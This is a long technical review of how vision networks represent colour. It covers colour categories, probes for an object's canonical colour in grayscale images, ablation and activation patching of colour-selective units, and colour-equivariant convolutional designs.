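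One possible explanation is that the tests measure different properties of the layer. A layer can have fixed borders between colours without having human colour categories. Gokan and Shapiro found first-layer categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which they attribute to the colours in the input. Such a layer could pass a test for fixed borders but score poorly against names such as red, orange and brown. The readouts were also trained differently. A classifier trained on particular hues can use any first-layer signals that separate them, while the odd-one-out classifier has to learn a comparison that works for any colour.

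### Evidence against human-like colour

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. They showed networks plain coloured squares and measured the cosine similarity between outputs, which depends only on the angle between the output vectors. They then compared it with colour similarity in JzAzBz, a space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The rank correlation was 0.50 for a ResNet and 0.42 for a vision transformer.

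The value was 0.95 for a wavelet-based algorithm, which measures patterns of variation at several scales in each colour channel and doesn't learn from labelled images. It was 0.75 for a convolutional network trained to copy artistic styles, so the training task seems to matter here too.

In an online survey, 100 people saw two pairs of colours at a time and chose the pair whose colours were more alike. Across 200 such comparisons, the wavelet algorithm matched the majority's choice 71% of the time, the style network 66%, the ResNet 56.5% and the transformer 46.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Even the distance between colours in JzAzBz matched the majority's choice only 73% of the time, so the comparisons were difficult.

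Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of the survey's 200 colour pairs because the ResNet and the wavelet algorithm strongly disagreed about them. The ResNet matched the majority of respondents in only 40.6% of the 96 comparisons made up entirely of such pairs, but in 71.1% of the other 104. The survey is good evidence that the ResNet makes mistakes that people don't, but the overall rate of 56.5% is not an estimate of how often it agrees with people about ordinary colours.

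A categorical code should do somewhat badly in this test, because it exaggerates differences between colours on either side of a category border. The ResNet represented greens and yellows as less alike than their distance in JzAzBz would suggest, which fits the stable border de Vries and colleagues found between yellow and green. But it also made errors that human-like categories can't explain. It represented red, green and blue squares as too similar, and a light brown and a purple as more alike than a light green and a light yellow.

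### Two less direct tests

A network could have human-like categories without matching the smallest colour differences people can see, or the reverse. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* examined those small differences in 50 networks. For each of 18 reference hues at four levels of chroma, the researchers used a standard colour-difference formula to define the region that people can't distinguish from the reference. They sampled 250 colours inside this region and 250 outside it, all as flat patches of equal luminance. They then selected the 250 colours whose outputs were closest to the network's output for the reference, and scored their overlap with the human region:

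IoU = (colours in both sets) / (colours in either set)

The best network's average score was about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that human-like thresholds don't emerge from current training methods. But this score is implausibly low. Choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the human region, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 were inside. The best of 50 networks would therefore be worse than chance, although the study's maps show partial agreement with the human regions. The calculation may have differed from the published description, so the scores are weak evidence either way.

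The method also selects 250 colours regardless of how sensitive the network is. It can therefore test the shape of the region of colours that a network treats as similar, but not its size, which a threshold normally measures. The study did not test whether sensitivity increases near the borders between colour names, as it would if the network represented colour categorically.

*Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (Bahador, 2025) reports categorical colour perception in a transformer, but the evidence is indirect. Bahador fine-tuned a ViT-Base, by training small additions to its attention layers, to predict properties such as the angle, length and colour of lines in artificial pictures. The network's mean error in predicting the *angle* ranged from 27.0° for orange lines to 38.1° for blue lines.

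A clustering algorithm then sorted the colours into four groups by the size of these errors. It grouped blue with purple, green with teal, and magenta with red, which looks human-like, but it put cyan, yellow, white, pink and orange together in the fourth group. The algorithm would have produced four groups whether or not the network had colour categories, and two colours can cause similar errors without the network representing them similarly.

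Lightness could also explain much of the pattern. The colours in the group with the smallest errors are mostly light, while blue and purple, which had the largest errors, are usually dark. If the background was dark, blue and purple lines would have been harder to see. The experiment shows that colour affected how well this network judged angles, but it doesn't show whether the network has colour categories.

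### How both results can be right

The ResNet-18 experiment and the 2023 study probably examined the same part of very similar networks, since both read the 512 outputs just before the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet. Their conclusions are therefore more likely to differ because of the stimuli, the colours and the readout than because of the networks.

De Vries and colleagues used words, which have many edges, and, in a later experiment, filled drawings. Nadler and colleagues used plain squares for their similarity measurements and human survey. A unit in a late layer that depends on shape as well as colour may respond more usefully to a drawing than to a square. But the type of stimulus can't explain everything, because in the 2023 study the ResNet's later layers represented simple colours more coherently than its earlier ones.

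The experiments also used different colours. The border experiment used a single circle of vivid hues, so it could find a border between green and blue without testing how the network relates a pale green to a dark one. The squares varied in lightness and chroma as well as hue, and all the models were least accurate when a pair included a very light or very dark colour. A network could therefore divide vivid hues much as people do and still give inaccurate similarities across the whole colour space.

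The readout may matter most. Suppose a layer has three units, one for lightness, one for red and one for green, and produces these outputs:

| Colour | Lightness unit | Red unit | Green unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light red | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark red | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Light green | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarity between light red and light green is 81/82, or about 0.99. Between light red and dark red it is about 0.94. By this measure, light red is more like light green than dark red, because the lightness unit dominates. But a trained readout can give the lightness unit zero weight and subtract the green unit from the red one. This gives +1 for both reds and −1 for the green, which separates the two categories.

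Igali and Shamoi provide a more direct measure of how tightly colours group together without a trained readout. For each colour, their silhouette score compares its average distance to other colours in its own category (a) with its average distance to those in the nearest other category (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

On shaded spheres, 11 transformers scored between 0.07 and 0.18. A colour that scores 0.1 is only slightly closer to its own category than to the nearest other one (at distances of 0.45 and 0.50, for example). The categories in this test also depended on saturation and lightness, which made them much narrower than red or green, so some overlap is natural. Even so, these outputs don't form compact, well-separated groups.

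The evidence suggests that ResNets represent vivid hues unevenly, with borders at particular hues, rather than perfectly smoothly. But these borders are much clearer in a trained readout than in the raw distances between outputs. Applying both methods to the same outputs, for colours that vary independently in hue, chroma and luminance, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of readout.

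## Does a colour probe read pixels or object knowledge?

If a linear probe predicts "yellow" for a photograph of a banana, the prediction may be based on the yellow pixels or on features that identify a banana. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained probes for 278 object attributes, including some colours. But they used full-colour photographs, so a probe for redness could have succeeded from the pixels alone.

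One remedy is to remove the colour from the photograph and test whether a probe can still predict the object's typical (canonical) colour. Chen and colleagues did this with 708 object classes. Their main difficulty was that a grayscale photograph still contains clues to colour.

### Lightness as a clue

In greyscale, pure yellow has a value of about 226 and pure blue about 29, so a probe could separate yellow objects from blue ones by lightness, without any information about what the objects are. Converting images of black, white and grey objects to greyscale removes almost nothing.

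Lightness is only a partial clue to colour, because many colours share the same grey value. *Multimodal Image Colorization* (2026) explains that software that colours old photographs therefore has to infer colours from the objects and the scene. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) tested whether one such network relied on lightness alone. The network couldn't recover the colours of a chart whose patches differed in lightness when shown in grayscale, but it could colour two recognisable vegetables that were about equally light. This demonstration used only a few pictures, and a probe trained for a different purpose might still use lightness.

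Chen and colleagues therefore added histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's grey values over the full range. A pixel's new value depends on its rank in the picture:

new value = 255 × (n(v) − n_min) / (N − n_min)

Here n(v) is the number of pixels with value v or lower, n_min is the number with the picture's lowest value, and N is the total.

If a flat yellow object (grey level 226) fills half of a picture and white (255) fills the rest, equalisation turns the object black (0) and leaves the background white. A blue object (29) on white gives the same picture. But on a mid-grey background (128), the yellow object becomes white on black and the blue one becomes black on white. Equalisation therefore removes information about how light an object is, but preserves whether it is lighter or darker than its surroundings.

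### Testing the probe on new objects

The colour labels came from an earlier dataset and from Wikidata, an open database. Chen and colleagues reduced them to ten: black, blue, brown, grey, green, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. They collected up to five photographs per class, each showing the object in its canonical colour. Pokémon characters dominated the Wikidata entries, so the researchers limited their number, leaving fifty Pokémon classes.

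The study covered five vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Two of them, CLIP and SigLIP, learn from captions. The other three were DINOv2, MAE (a masked autoencoder) and Swin-V2 (a transformer that processes an image in stages). For each of 12 layers, the researchers averaged the outputs over all patches and trained a probe to choose among the ten colours.

The probe trained on four-fifths of the classes and predicted the colours of the rest, and the held-out fifth rotated until every class had been tested. A probe tested on bananas had therefore never trained on bananas, although the encoder probably had. To predict "yellow", it had to use something that bananas share with the yellow objects in its training set, such as lemons or daffodils.

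If the researchers had instead held out single photographs, the probe could have memorised a colour for each object. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this kind of memorisation in language models. They gave every word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. The labels had no pattern, so the probe could succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

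selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe identified each word's part of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a more powerful probe did so with 97.3%. On the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivity, the drop in accuracy from the real task to the control task, was 26.0 and 4.5 points. The more powerful probe could therefore have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising words.

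The equivalent control task for colour would give each class a random colour label, so that bananas might be "purple" and lemons "black". This would be pointless when whole classes are held out, because no probe could do better than chance at predicting the random label for bananas from the labels of other objects. Holding out classes already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising the colour of each object, which is the main thing a control task would check.

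### How much colour remains decodable?

A probe that always answered "white", the most common label, would be right for 99 of the 708 classes (13.98%). The table gives probe accuracy for four sizes of DINOv2, each at its best layer.

| Network | Parameters | Colour (%) | Grayscale (%) | Grayscale and equalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 22 million | 71.1 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 77.0 | 48.6 | 43.8 |
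| DINOv2-L | 304 million | 79.4 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 80.6 | 51.8 | 48.0 |

Much of the accuracy on colour photographs came from visible colour, since removing it lowered accuracy by 25 to 29 points. Equalisation lowered it by another 4 to 5 points, probably in part because it removed lightness clues. It also gives photographs an unnatural contrast, which may make the objects harder to recognise. Accuracy rose with model size in every column, but a 50-fold increase in parameters added only about 6 points after both controls.

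The five encoders performed similarly at the Base size. Their best layers scored between 40.2% (Swin-V2) and 43.8% (DINOv2) after both controls, and the confidence intervals overlap. CLIP scored 41.5%, so learning from captions gave no clear advantage.

All these results are far above the 13.98% baseline, but that baseline is too easy to beat. In the dataset, 69 classes are black, 99 white and 48 grey. These 216 classes stay the same colour when images are converted to grayscale. If a probe identified all of them by lightness and predicted "yellow", the most common of the other labels, for everything else, it would be right for 216 + 90 = 306 classes, or 43.2%, almost exactly DINOv2-B's score.

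A real probe is unlikely to do this, because equalisation disturbs lightness and a pale yellow object can look white in grayscale. But the calculation shows that we can't judge from the overall score how well the probe predicts colours such as red and blue. Separate results for the 492 classes with those colours would be much more informative.

### Blue strawberries in grayscale

Chen and colleagues checked their controls with Visual CounterFact, a set of 575 pairs of original and recoloured photographs of objects, such as a red strawberry and a blue one. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues made the set for *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). They started with objects on white backgrounds, outlined each object with software, and changed its hue while keeping its texture and shading.

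After grayscale conversion and equalisation, a probe for the recoloured object's actual colour did little better than always choosing the most common label. Probes for the canonical colour scored well above their own baseline and did about equally well on the originals and the recoloured copies. The remaining signal therefore matched the object's usual colour, such as red for a strawberry, better than its colour in the recoloured picture.

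This check is good evidence that the new colour left no usable trace, but weaker evidence against lightness clues in general, because the recolouring kept the original shading. If a strawberry changes from (200, 50, 50) to (50, 50, 200), its grey value falls only from about 95 to 67. On a white background, equalisation could make the two copies almost identical. If the original's lightness pattern gave a clue to the object's canonical colour, the recoloured copy would contain much the same clue.

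### Does the colour come from recognising the object?

If the probe relies on object knowledge, colour should become decodable in the same layers as object identity. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to classify the object as one of all 708 classes. These probes needed training examples from every class, so the researchers held out one photograph per class instead of whole classes.

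Object recognition improved with depth in all five encoders. Colour accuracy generally rose from the early to the middle layers, but in some encoders it was already high before object recognition peaked. Colour accuracy then fell towards the final layer in MAE and, to a lesser extent, in SigLIP and DINOv2. Across layers, colour accuracy and object recognition had a strong positive rank correlation in every encoder, and it was strongest in CLIP and DINOv2.

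The correlation is weak evidence of a causal link, since any two properties that improve with depth will correlate. The mismatches are more informative. Colour that becomes decodable before the object does may come from texture or from a broad category such as "plant". MAE's colour score (40.3%) was also close to the others', although its object recognition was clearly worse.

Another test counted how often the colour probe's answer matched the canonical colour of the object that the object probe predicted, even if that object was wrong. If the object probe classifies a banana as a lemon and the colour probe outputs "yellow", this counts as a match.

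In the later layers of every encoder except MAE, they matched in about 55% to 65% of cases. The colour probe named the true colour less often, in at most 43.8% of cases for these encoders. Its mistakes therefore tend to fit the object probe's mistakes, as expected if both depend on what the object looks like. Both probes use the same outputs, so a shared feature such as a smooth, rounded surface could lead the object probe to predict "lemon" and the colour probe to predict "yellow". The matches therefore don't show that the encoder first identifies a lemon and then retrieves "yellow".

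The results for a larger CLIP network suggest that canonical colour is only partly organised as a property that different objects share. After both controls, its object probe was right 65.0% of the time and its colour probe 43.9%. Looking up the canonical colour of each object the probe predicted would give the right colour at least 65.0% of the time, since every correct object would lead to the correct colour. Any network that distinguishes objects contains canonical colour in this indirect sense. The held-out test is more demanding because it requires a common signal for yellow that extends to new objects.

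### Texture, material and type

Even with held-out classes, a probe can still rely on a real property that correlates with colour. If 40% of the plants in the training set are green, a probe that recognises plants and answers "green" will be right for about 40% of new plants, without any information about each plant's colour. A control task can't detect this either, because its random labels remove the correlation between plants and green.

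Oneata and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts in their own probes, which they also tested on unseen objects. For example, everything in their "tastes good" group was food, so a probe could predict the attribute by recognising food. Across attributes, probes tended to do better when more of the positive examples belonged to one broad category, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.59 for trained vision encoders.

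A SigLIP network with random weights scored 15.4 on average, compared with 50.1 for the trained version, on a scale where guessing gives about 0. Even an untrained network can therefore provide useful information, so it would be a stricter baseline for canonical colour than always answering "white".

Texture and material are other possible clues. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, blurring a picture of a zucchini changed its predicted colours, possibly because the blur removed the skin's texture. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) found that a linear transformation of an encoder's features could add plausible colours to grayscale pictures. The transformation worked reliably for skin, trees, grass and sky, which have distinctive textures as well as predictable colours.

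Chen and colleagues don't count texture and material as confounds, because they claim only that canonical colour is decodable *through* features of the object. That is reasonable, but "object knowledge" then covers both the specific fact that bananas are yellow and the general tendency of leafy textures to be green.

A macaque study shows how a stricter test could work. In *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on three animals' brain responses to red, green and yellow stripes of equal luminance, then tested it on responses to grayscale pictures of familiar food, such as strawberries, kiwis and bananas. The stripes contained no information about the texture or type of food, so the classifier couldn't learn to rely on either. Its accuracy was above chance in six of seven colour-sensitive regions.

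The same design would suit vision encoders. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for colour and grayscale photographs, so their results don't show whether the "yellow" of a grayscale banana resembles the encoder's response to visible yellow. Training a probe on plain coloured patches and testing it on grayscale objects could show this. The results would still need careful interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues also found a small effect in the first visual area of the cortex, where object knowledge is a less obvious explanation.

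### After vision-language training

Many vision encoders become part of a vision-language model, in which an interface passes the encoder's outputs to a language model that answers questions about pictures. Further training of the whole system can change the encoder, so Chen and colleagues compared three encoders before and after this training. The table gives the best accuracy on equalised grayscale photographs, and the last column shows how much could be decoded from the image tokens inside the language model.

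| Encoder and later model | Task | Original encoder (%) | After training (%) | Inside the language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Molmo | Colour | 43.9 | 36.8 | 42.7 |
| CLIP, Molmo | Object | 65.0 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| CLIP, mPLUG-Owl | Colour | 43.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| CLIP, mPLUG-Owl | Object | 64.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
| SigLIP, PaliGemma | Colour | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| SigLIP, PaliGemma | Object | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 |

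In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, both kinds of information became harder to decode from the encoder but could be decoded again later in the model. In mPLUG-Owl, object recognition recovered mostly at the interface, before the language model. Accuracy stayed near the baseline with blank images, so the language model wasn't supplying the answers without visual input.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training changed the form of the information rather than removing it. The models' structure supports this, because the language model receives the picture only through the encoder. Whatever information later identifies the object must have been in the encoder's outputs, even if a linear probe on their average couldn't read it. However, once the object is identifiable, the language model could add its own information about the object's usual colour.

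mPLUG-Owl also provides some of the best evidence that the colour probe doesn't depend entirely on exact object identity. Its encoder's object accuracy fell from 64.4% to 7.0%, but its colour accuracy was still 30.8%, more than twice the baseline. Broad categories or textures could explain the difference. So could the number of examples, since the object probe has at most four training photographs per class and the colour probe has hundreds per colour.

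The type of encoder doesn't determine whether information becomes harder to decode. PaliGemma hardly changed SigLIP, but *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision changed it more. The original SigLIP outperformed the retrained version, measured after the interface, on all six tasks. The language model's best image tokens recovered some or all of the loss. The six tasks involved outlining objects and matching points between images, so they don't show what happened to colour.

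### From decoding to use

Chen and colleagues also showed the three models the grayscale photographs and asked for each object's typical colour. Molmo answered correctly for 44.5% of the classes, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for only 4.1%. Yet a probe could decode the typical colour from PaliGemma's image tokens with 43.2% accuracy. The wording of the question or the form of the answers may explain some of the gap, but decodable information doesn't always reach the output.

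There is even less reason to assume that an image classifier uses canonical colour. *Probing Classifiers* describes experiments in which probes decoded a property that was the same in every training example, so it couldn't have helped the network with its task. Canonical colour may be a similar by-product. If a network has to recognise a grey banana before it can infer that the object is usually yellow, the inference comes too late to help with recognition.

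In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models use knowledge of an object's typical colour. When they disabled a few attention heads, 68% to 96% of answers about typical colour switched to the colour in the picture. Those heads are in the language model, so the result doesn't show that an image classifier uses typical colour to name objects.

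## What happens when colour processing is removed or altered?

To find out which layers supply the colour information a classifier uses, researchers have to change the colour signal inside the network and see whether its answers change. Few studies have done this. The most direct evidence comes from one that removed colour-selective units from the last block of three convolutional networks. Other evidence comes from networks redesigned and retrained to handle colour differently.

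### Two ways to silence a unit

An experimenter can ablate a unit by fixing its output at zero (zero ablation) or at its average over many images (mean ablation). The choice matters because the unit may almost never produce zero.

Suppose a unit that responds to the absence of colour has an output u between 60 and 100 on ordinary photographs, with an average of 80. A later unit computes max(0, 50 − u), which is normally zero. Zero ablation sets u to 0, which raises the later unit's output to 50 on every photograph, and this false signal may itself cause mistakes. Mean ablation sets u to 80, so the later unit's output stays at zero.

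A unit's average output isn't always neutral either. A unit that computes R − G might average +10 because orange is common in photographs. On a grey picture, mean ablation would replace its normal output of 0 with +10, adding a faint reddish signal.

### Colour units against random units

Removing any large group of units tends to do some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. For example, a researcher might ablate 50 colour-selective units in one layer, then restore them and ablate 50 random units from the same layer.

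| Units ablated | Accuracy lost on colour images (points) | Accuracy lost on grayscale images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 colour-selective units | 6 | 1 |
| 50 random units | 2 | 2 |

Removing the colour-selective units lowered accuracy by 5 points more on colour images than on grayscale ones, while removing random units lowered it equally on both. General damage to the network can't explain this difference, because it would also lower accuracy on the grayscale images. The result supports the claim that the network uses the colour-selective units when colour is present. It doesn't show that the network uses hue to identify the object, since the units may use colour contrast to find outlines.

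The loss on grayscale images is small partly because a unit that computes R − G already outputs 0 on them, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The comparison between the 6-point and 2-point losses on colour images therefore matters most, and one random group isn't enough to interpret it. If removing each of 20 random groups caused losses ranging from 0.5 to 7 points, a 6-point loss would be unremarkable. The random units should also respond about as strongly as the chosen ones, because removing strong signals usually causes a larger loss.

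### Patching colour into a grayscale run

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from a different image. For colour, the experimenter can run the network on a photograph, save its activations, and then run it on the grayscale copy with some of the saved activations put in. If s is the score for the correct category, then:

recovery = (s_patched − s_grey) / (s_colour − s_grey)

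With scores of 8 in colour, 3 in grayscale and 6 after patching, the recovery is 3/5, or 0.6.

According to *PatchLens* (2026), a shift in the output means that the patched activation was sufficient to produce the behaviour, and no shift means that the relevant information was elsewhere. The second inference can fail when the network needs two activations together. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, c + d − 100), where c and d are both 100 for the colour photograph and 0 for the grayscale copy. Patching either one alone into the grayscale run leaves the unit's output at 0.

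Patching too much is also uninformative. In a plain chain of layers, everything after a layer depends only on that layer's output, so replacing the whole output gives a recovery of 1 at every layer, no matter where the network processes colour. The same is true of a transformer if the experimenter replaces the running total for every token. Comparing layers requires patching something smaller, such as a few units, a few positions or what a single layer adds to the total.

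Another option is to patch only the directions that carry colour. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes a version of this for scene depth in a vision transformer. The researchers removed the direction that a linear probe used to read depth from the network's hidden states, and compared the damage with that from removing each of ten random directions. They also swapped only the depth component between pairs of images, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. A colour version would need at least two directions, because hue and chroma form a disc, and removing only the red–green direction would leave the blue–yellow one intact.

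Patching activations only at an object's position can give misleading results in late layers. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on pictures where the background or an accompanying object was a misleading cue. They replaced activations at the cue's position with those from a matching picture without the cue. In early layers, this undid much of the cue's effect on the answer. In most cases it stopped working later in the network, typically 57% to 66% of the way through, partly because the information had spread to other positions. The study didn't test colour, but a bird's colour could spread in the same way, so a late patch over the bird might have little effect even if the network was still using its colour.

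*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about pictures. Patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, but patching the full sequence had a much larger effect.

### What ablation has found

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 by setting their weights and biases to zero. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one unit in the fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

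Some of the 365 categories will show large losses by chance, so picking the worst one exaggerates the effect of removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which are mixtures of many units, and again picked the worst category. These losses were smaller than those from removing individual units, which suggests that individual units specialise.

They didn't select units by colour, but their results show why an ablation study of colour units should report accuracy for each category. If removing the units lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on 20 kinds of fruit and flower and had no effect on the other 980 ImageNet categories, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points.

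In 2023, Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues selected units by colour sensitivity, which they noted no earlier ablation study had done. In the last convolutional block of the VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 networks whose hue preferences they had measured, they sorted units into four bands by how much of their response to their preferred patches disappeared in grayscale. They then switched off one band at a time.

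Removing the more colour-selective bands tended to reduce accuracy more, but with large exceptions. In DenseNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, removing the two upper bands lowered accuracy by 14 and 16 points, a severe loss for a network that classified only 28% of images correctly. In VGG trained on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the largest loss (21 points) came from removing the second-lowest band. In ResNet, removing a band never lowered accuracy by more than 2 points on any dataset.

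The study didn't ablate equally many random units for comparison, so some of these losses may come from removing units of any kind. The bands also contained different numbers of units. Across bands and datasets, the share of units in a band had almost no correlation with the accuracy lost in VGG and DenseNet (0.01 and −0.09), and a weak one in ResNet (0.35). Band size is therefore unlikely to explain the overall trend, but these correlations don't replace a random-unit control. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues first tried ten narrower bands and found no significant changes, so the result also depends on how they grouped the units. They tested only the last block, so they can't show whether earlier layers matter more.

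The blog post *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers* describes patching activations from colour images into their grayscale copies, using a 12-layer transformer and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Patching one layer at a time had no distinctive effect. Patching three neighbouring layers at a time changed the probability of the correct category most around the fourth layer and near the end of the network.

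This is weak evidence about where the network uses colour, because the post doesn't make clear what the experiment replaced. The post describes replacing the values of all tokens after a layer. If those values were the running total, replacing them after any layer would have restored the colour result completely. The effects differed between layers, so the experiment must have replaced something else, perhaps only the output of attention.

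Sparse features may allow a more precise test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a graffiti feature that contributed to the answer "freight car", because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. The researchers replaced this feature and similar ones for other categories with their median values. A score for distinguishing the real object from a picture with only the misleading cue then rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Doing the same to the green features that the researchers traced in layers 0 to 5 for a Granny Smith apple would show how much the apple classification depends on them.

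### When removing a unit changes nothing

More than one unit in a network can do the same job. Suppose the network's answer depends on max(c₁, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the outputs of two units, and both are 100 for an orange object. Removing either unit leaves the maximum at 100, while removing both lowers it to 0. An experimenter who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

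Dropout can encourage this kind of redundancy by switching off random units during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer, the largest losses from removing single units became much smaller. Redundancy may also explain the small losses in ResNet-50, whose last block has 2,048 output units compared with VGG's 512, although the ablation study didn't test this.

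*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a related problem in an image generator. When the prompt asked for a red apple, suppressing the generator's features for red usually produced a green one. Strengthening the features for blue had no visible effect, but doing both produced a blue apple in three of five attempts. Testing the blue features alone would therefore not have revealed their influence. These results come from a single prompt, and a classifier may behave differently.

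Patching from a grayscale copy has the same drawbacks as any grayscale test, because the copy is unlike most of the network's training images and may lack some outlines. A recoloured copy with the same luminance as the original photograph would preserve more of the outlines and keep most colour units active, though its new colours may also be unlike those in training.

### A connection from early to late layers

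Besides removing units, Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues tested whether late layers would benefit from more direct access to early colour signals. Inspired by a direct pathway in the brain between the thalamus and visual area V4, they added a long skip connection, which carries the output of the first block straight to the last. In VGG, the connection shrinks the 64 feature maps of the first block from 112 × 112 to 14 × 14 positions and places them alongside the 512 maps from the fourth block.

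The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the connection.

| Dataset | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 64 → 74 | 68 → 75 | 66 → 70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 → 23 | 28 → 29 | 24 → 27 |
| Birds | 47 → 62 | 60 → 77 | 65 → 74 |
| Flowers | 25 → 43 | 48 → 57 | 45 → 57 |

Every network improved, with the largest gains on birds and flowers, which colour often helps to identify. The connection added less than 3% to the number of weights, so the extra size probably doesn't explain the gains. But early layers also carry fine texture and lightness edges, which could help to distinguish species. Training the networks with and without the connection on grayscale images would separate these explanations, since most of the gain should disappear if colour were responsible.

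The connection had a mixed effect on colour selectivity. It increased the share of units with low selectivity, but removing the most selective units tended to reduce performance more in the modified networks. The extra loss was 9 points for VGG on flowers and 10 for ResNet on Tiny ImageNet. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues base their claim of improved colour selectivity mainly on these ablations.

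Some of that difference may arise because the modified networks were more accurate to begin with. If removing these units made both versions of VGG lose 40% of their correct answers on flowers, the original's accuracy would fall by 10 points (from 25%) and the modified version's by 17.2 (from 43%). That 7.2-point gap would appear even if the modified version relied no more on colour than the original. The researchers also accept that the connection probably helps with colourless textures.

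### Sharing shapes across hues

A network that has seen mostly red cars may struggle with a blue one, because it has to learn the shape of a car separately for each colour. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* by applying every filter in several hues. A layer is equivariant to hue if changing the input's hue rearranges the layer's outputs in a predictable way, and invariant if the outputs don't change.

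The main version uses three hues, 120° apart. A 120° rotation around the grey axis moves each RGB value to the next channel, so a filter that computes R − G gains two copies that compute G − B and B − R. An orange pixel (200, 100, 50) gives 100, 50 and −150. Rotating its hue by 120° produces a green pixel (50, 200, 100), which gives −150, 100 and 50, the same numbers moved one place along. Later layers keep the three sets of outputs separate but share their weights, so whatever the network learns about a shape in one hue also applies to the other two. If the network then keeps only the largest of the three numbers, both pixels give 100, and it can no longer distinguish them.

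Sharing helps most when some colours are rare in training. In one experiment, networks classified handwritten numbers by both digit and colour, with few training examples of some combinations. The equivariant network reached 91.4% accuracy and an ordinary one 71.6%. Networks invariant to hue scored below 30% because they could recognise the digit but could not distinguish the three colours.

The method is only approximate for rotations other than multiples of 120°. Rotating pure red (255, 0, 0) by 60° gives (170, 170, −85), and no pixel can have a negative value. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, avoided this by shifting the hue of the image rather than the filters. With four hues, their network had a lower error rate than an ordinary ResNet on car models (20.4% against 25.4%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (34.7% against 32.0%). They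 also built a version that shares filters across levels of saturation. On tissue samples from a hospital that wasn't in the training set, its error rate was 16.1%, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 28.8% for the hue-sharing design of Lengyel and colleagues. Sharing across hues therefore didn't help when the images differed mainly in saturation.

Saturation is harder to share exactly, because it has a maximum. A saturation of 0.8 raised by 0.5 stops at 1, and lowering it by 0.5 then gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, solved this by mapping the saturation range onto a circle, which has no endpoints. Their measure of equivariance error fell from 0.445 to less than 0.00001.

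### Which stages to change

Lengyel and colleagues also varied how many of ResNet-18's four stages shared filters across hues. This is the closest these studies come to a layer-by-layer comparison. After the last shared stage, the network combines the three hue copies and continues with ordinary layers. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the number of channels in the network's narrowest layers. The hue-shifted figures are averages over shifts around the whole hue circle.

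| Stages that share filters | Original images (%) | Hue-shifted images (%) | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.71 | 54.72 | 64 |
| First | 70.05 | 63.02 | 63 |
| First two | 70.02 | 62.26 | 63 |
| First three | 69.35 | 60.95 | 61 |
| All four | 66.85 | 56.90 | 55 |

Changing only the first stage gave the best results on both sets of images. Results declined when four stages were changed, but that network was also narrower, to keep the number of weights about equal, so the decline isn't clear evidence that late layers need separate filters for each hue.

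The best number of shared stages depends on the dataset. When networks were trained on flower images with random colour changes, accuracy was 68.8% for the ordinary network, 71.7% with two shared stages and 74.2% with four. Lengyel and colleagues found that sharing in late stages helped most on datasets where an ordinary network had learned more colour-selective units.

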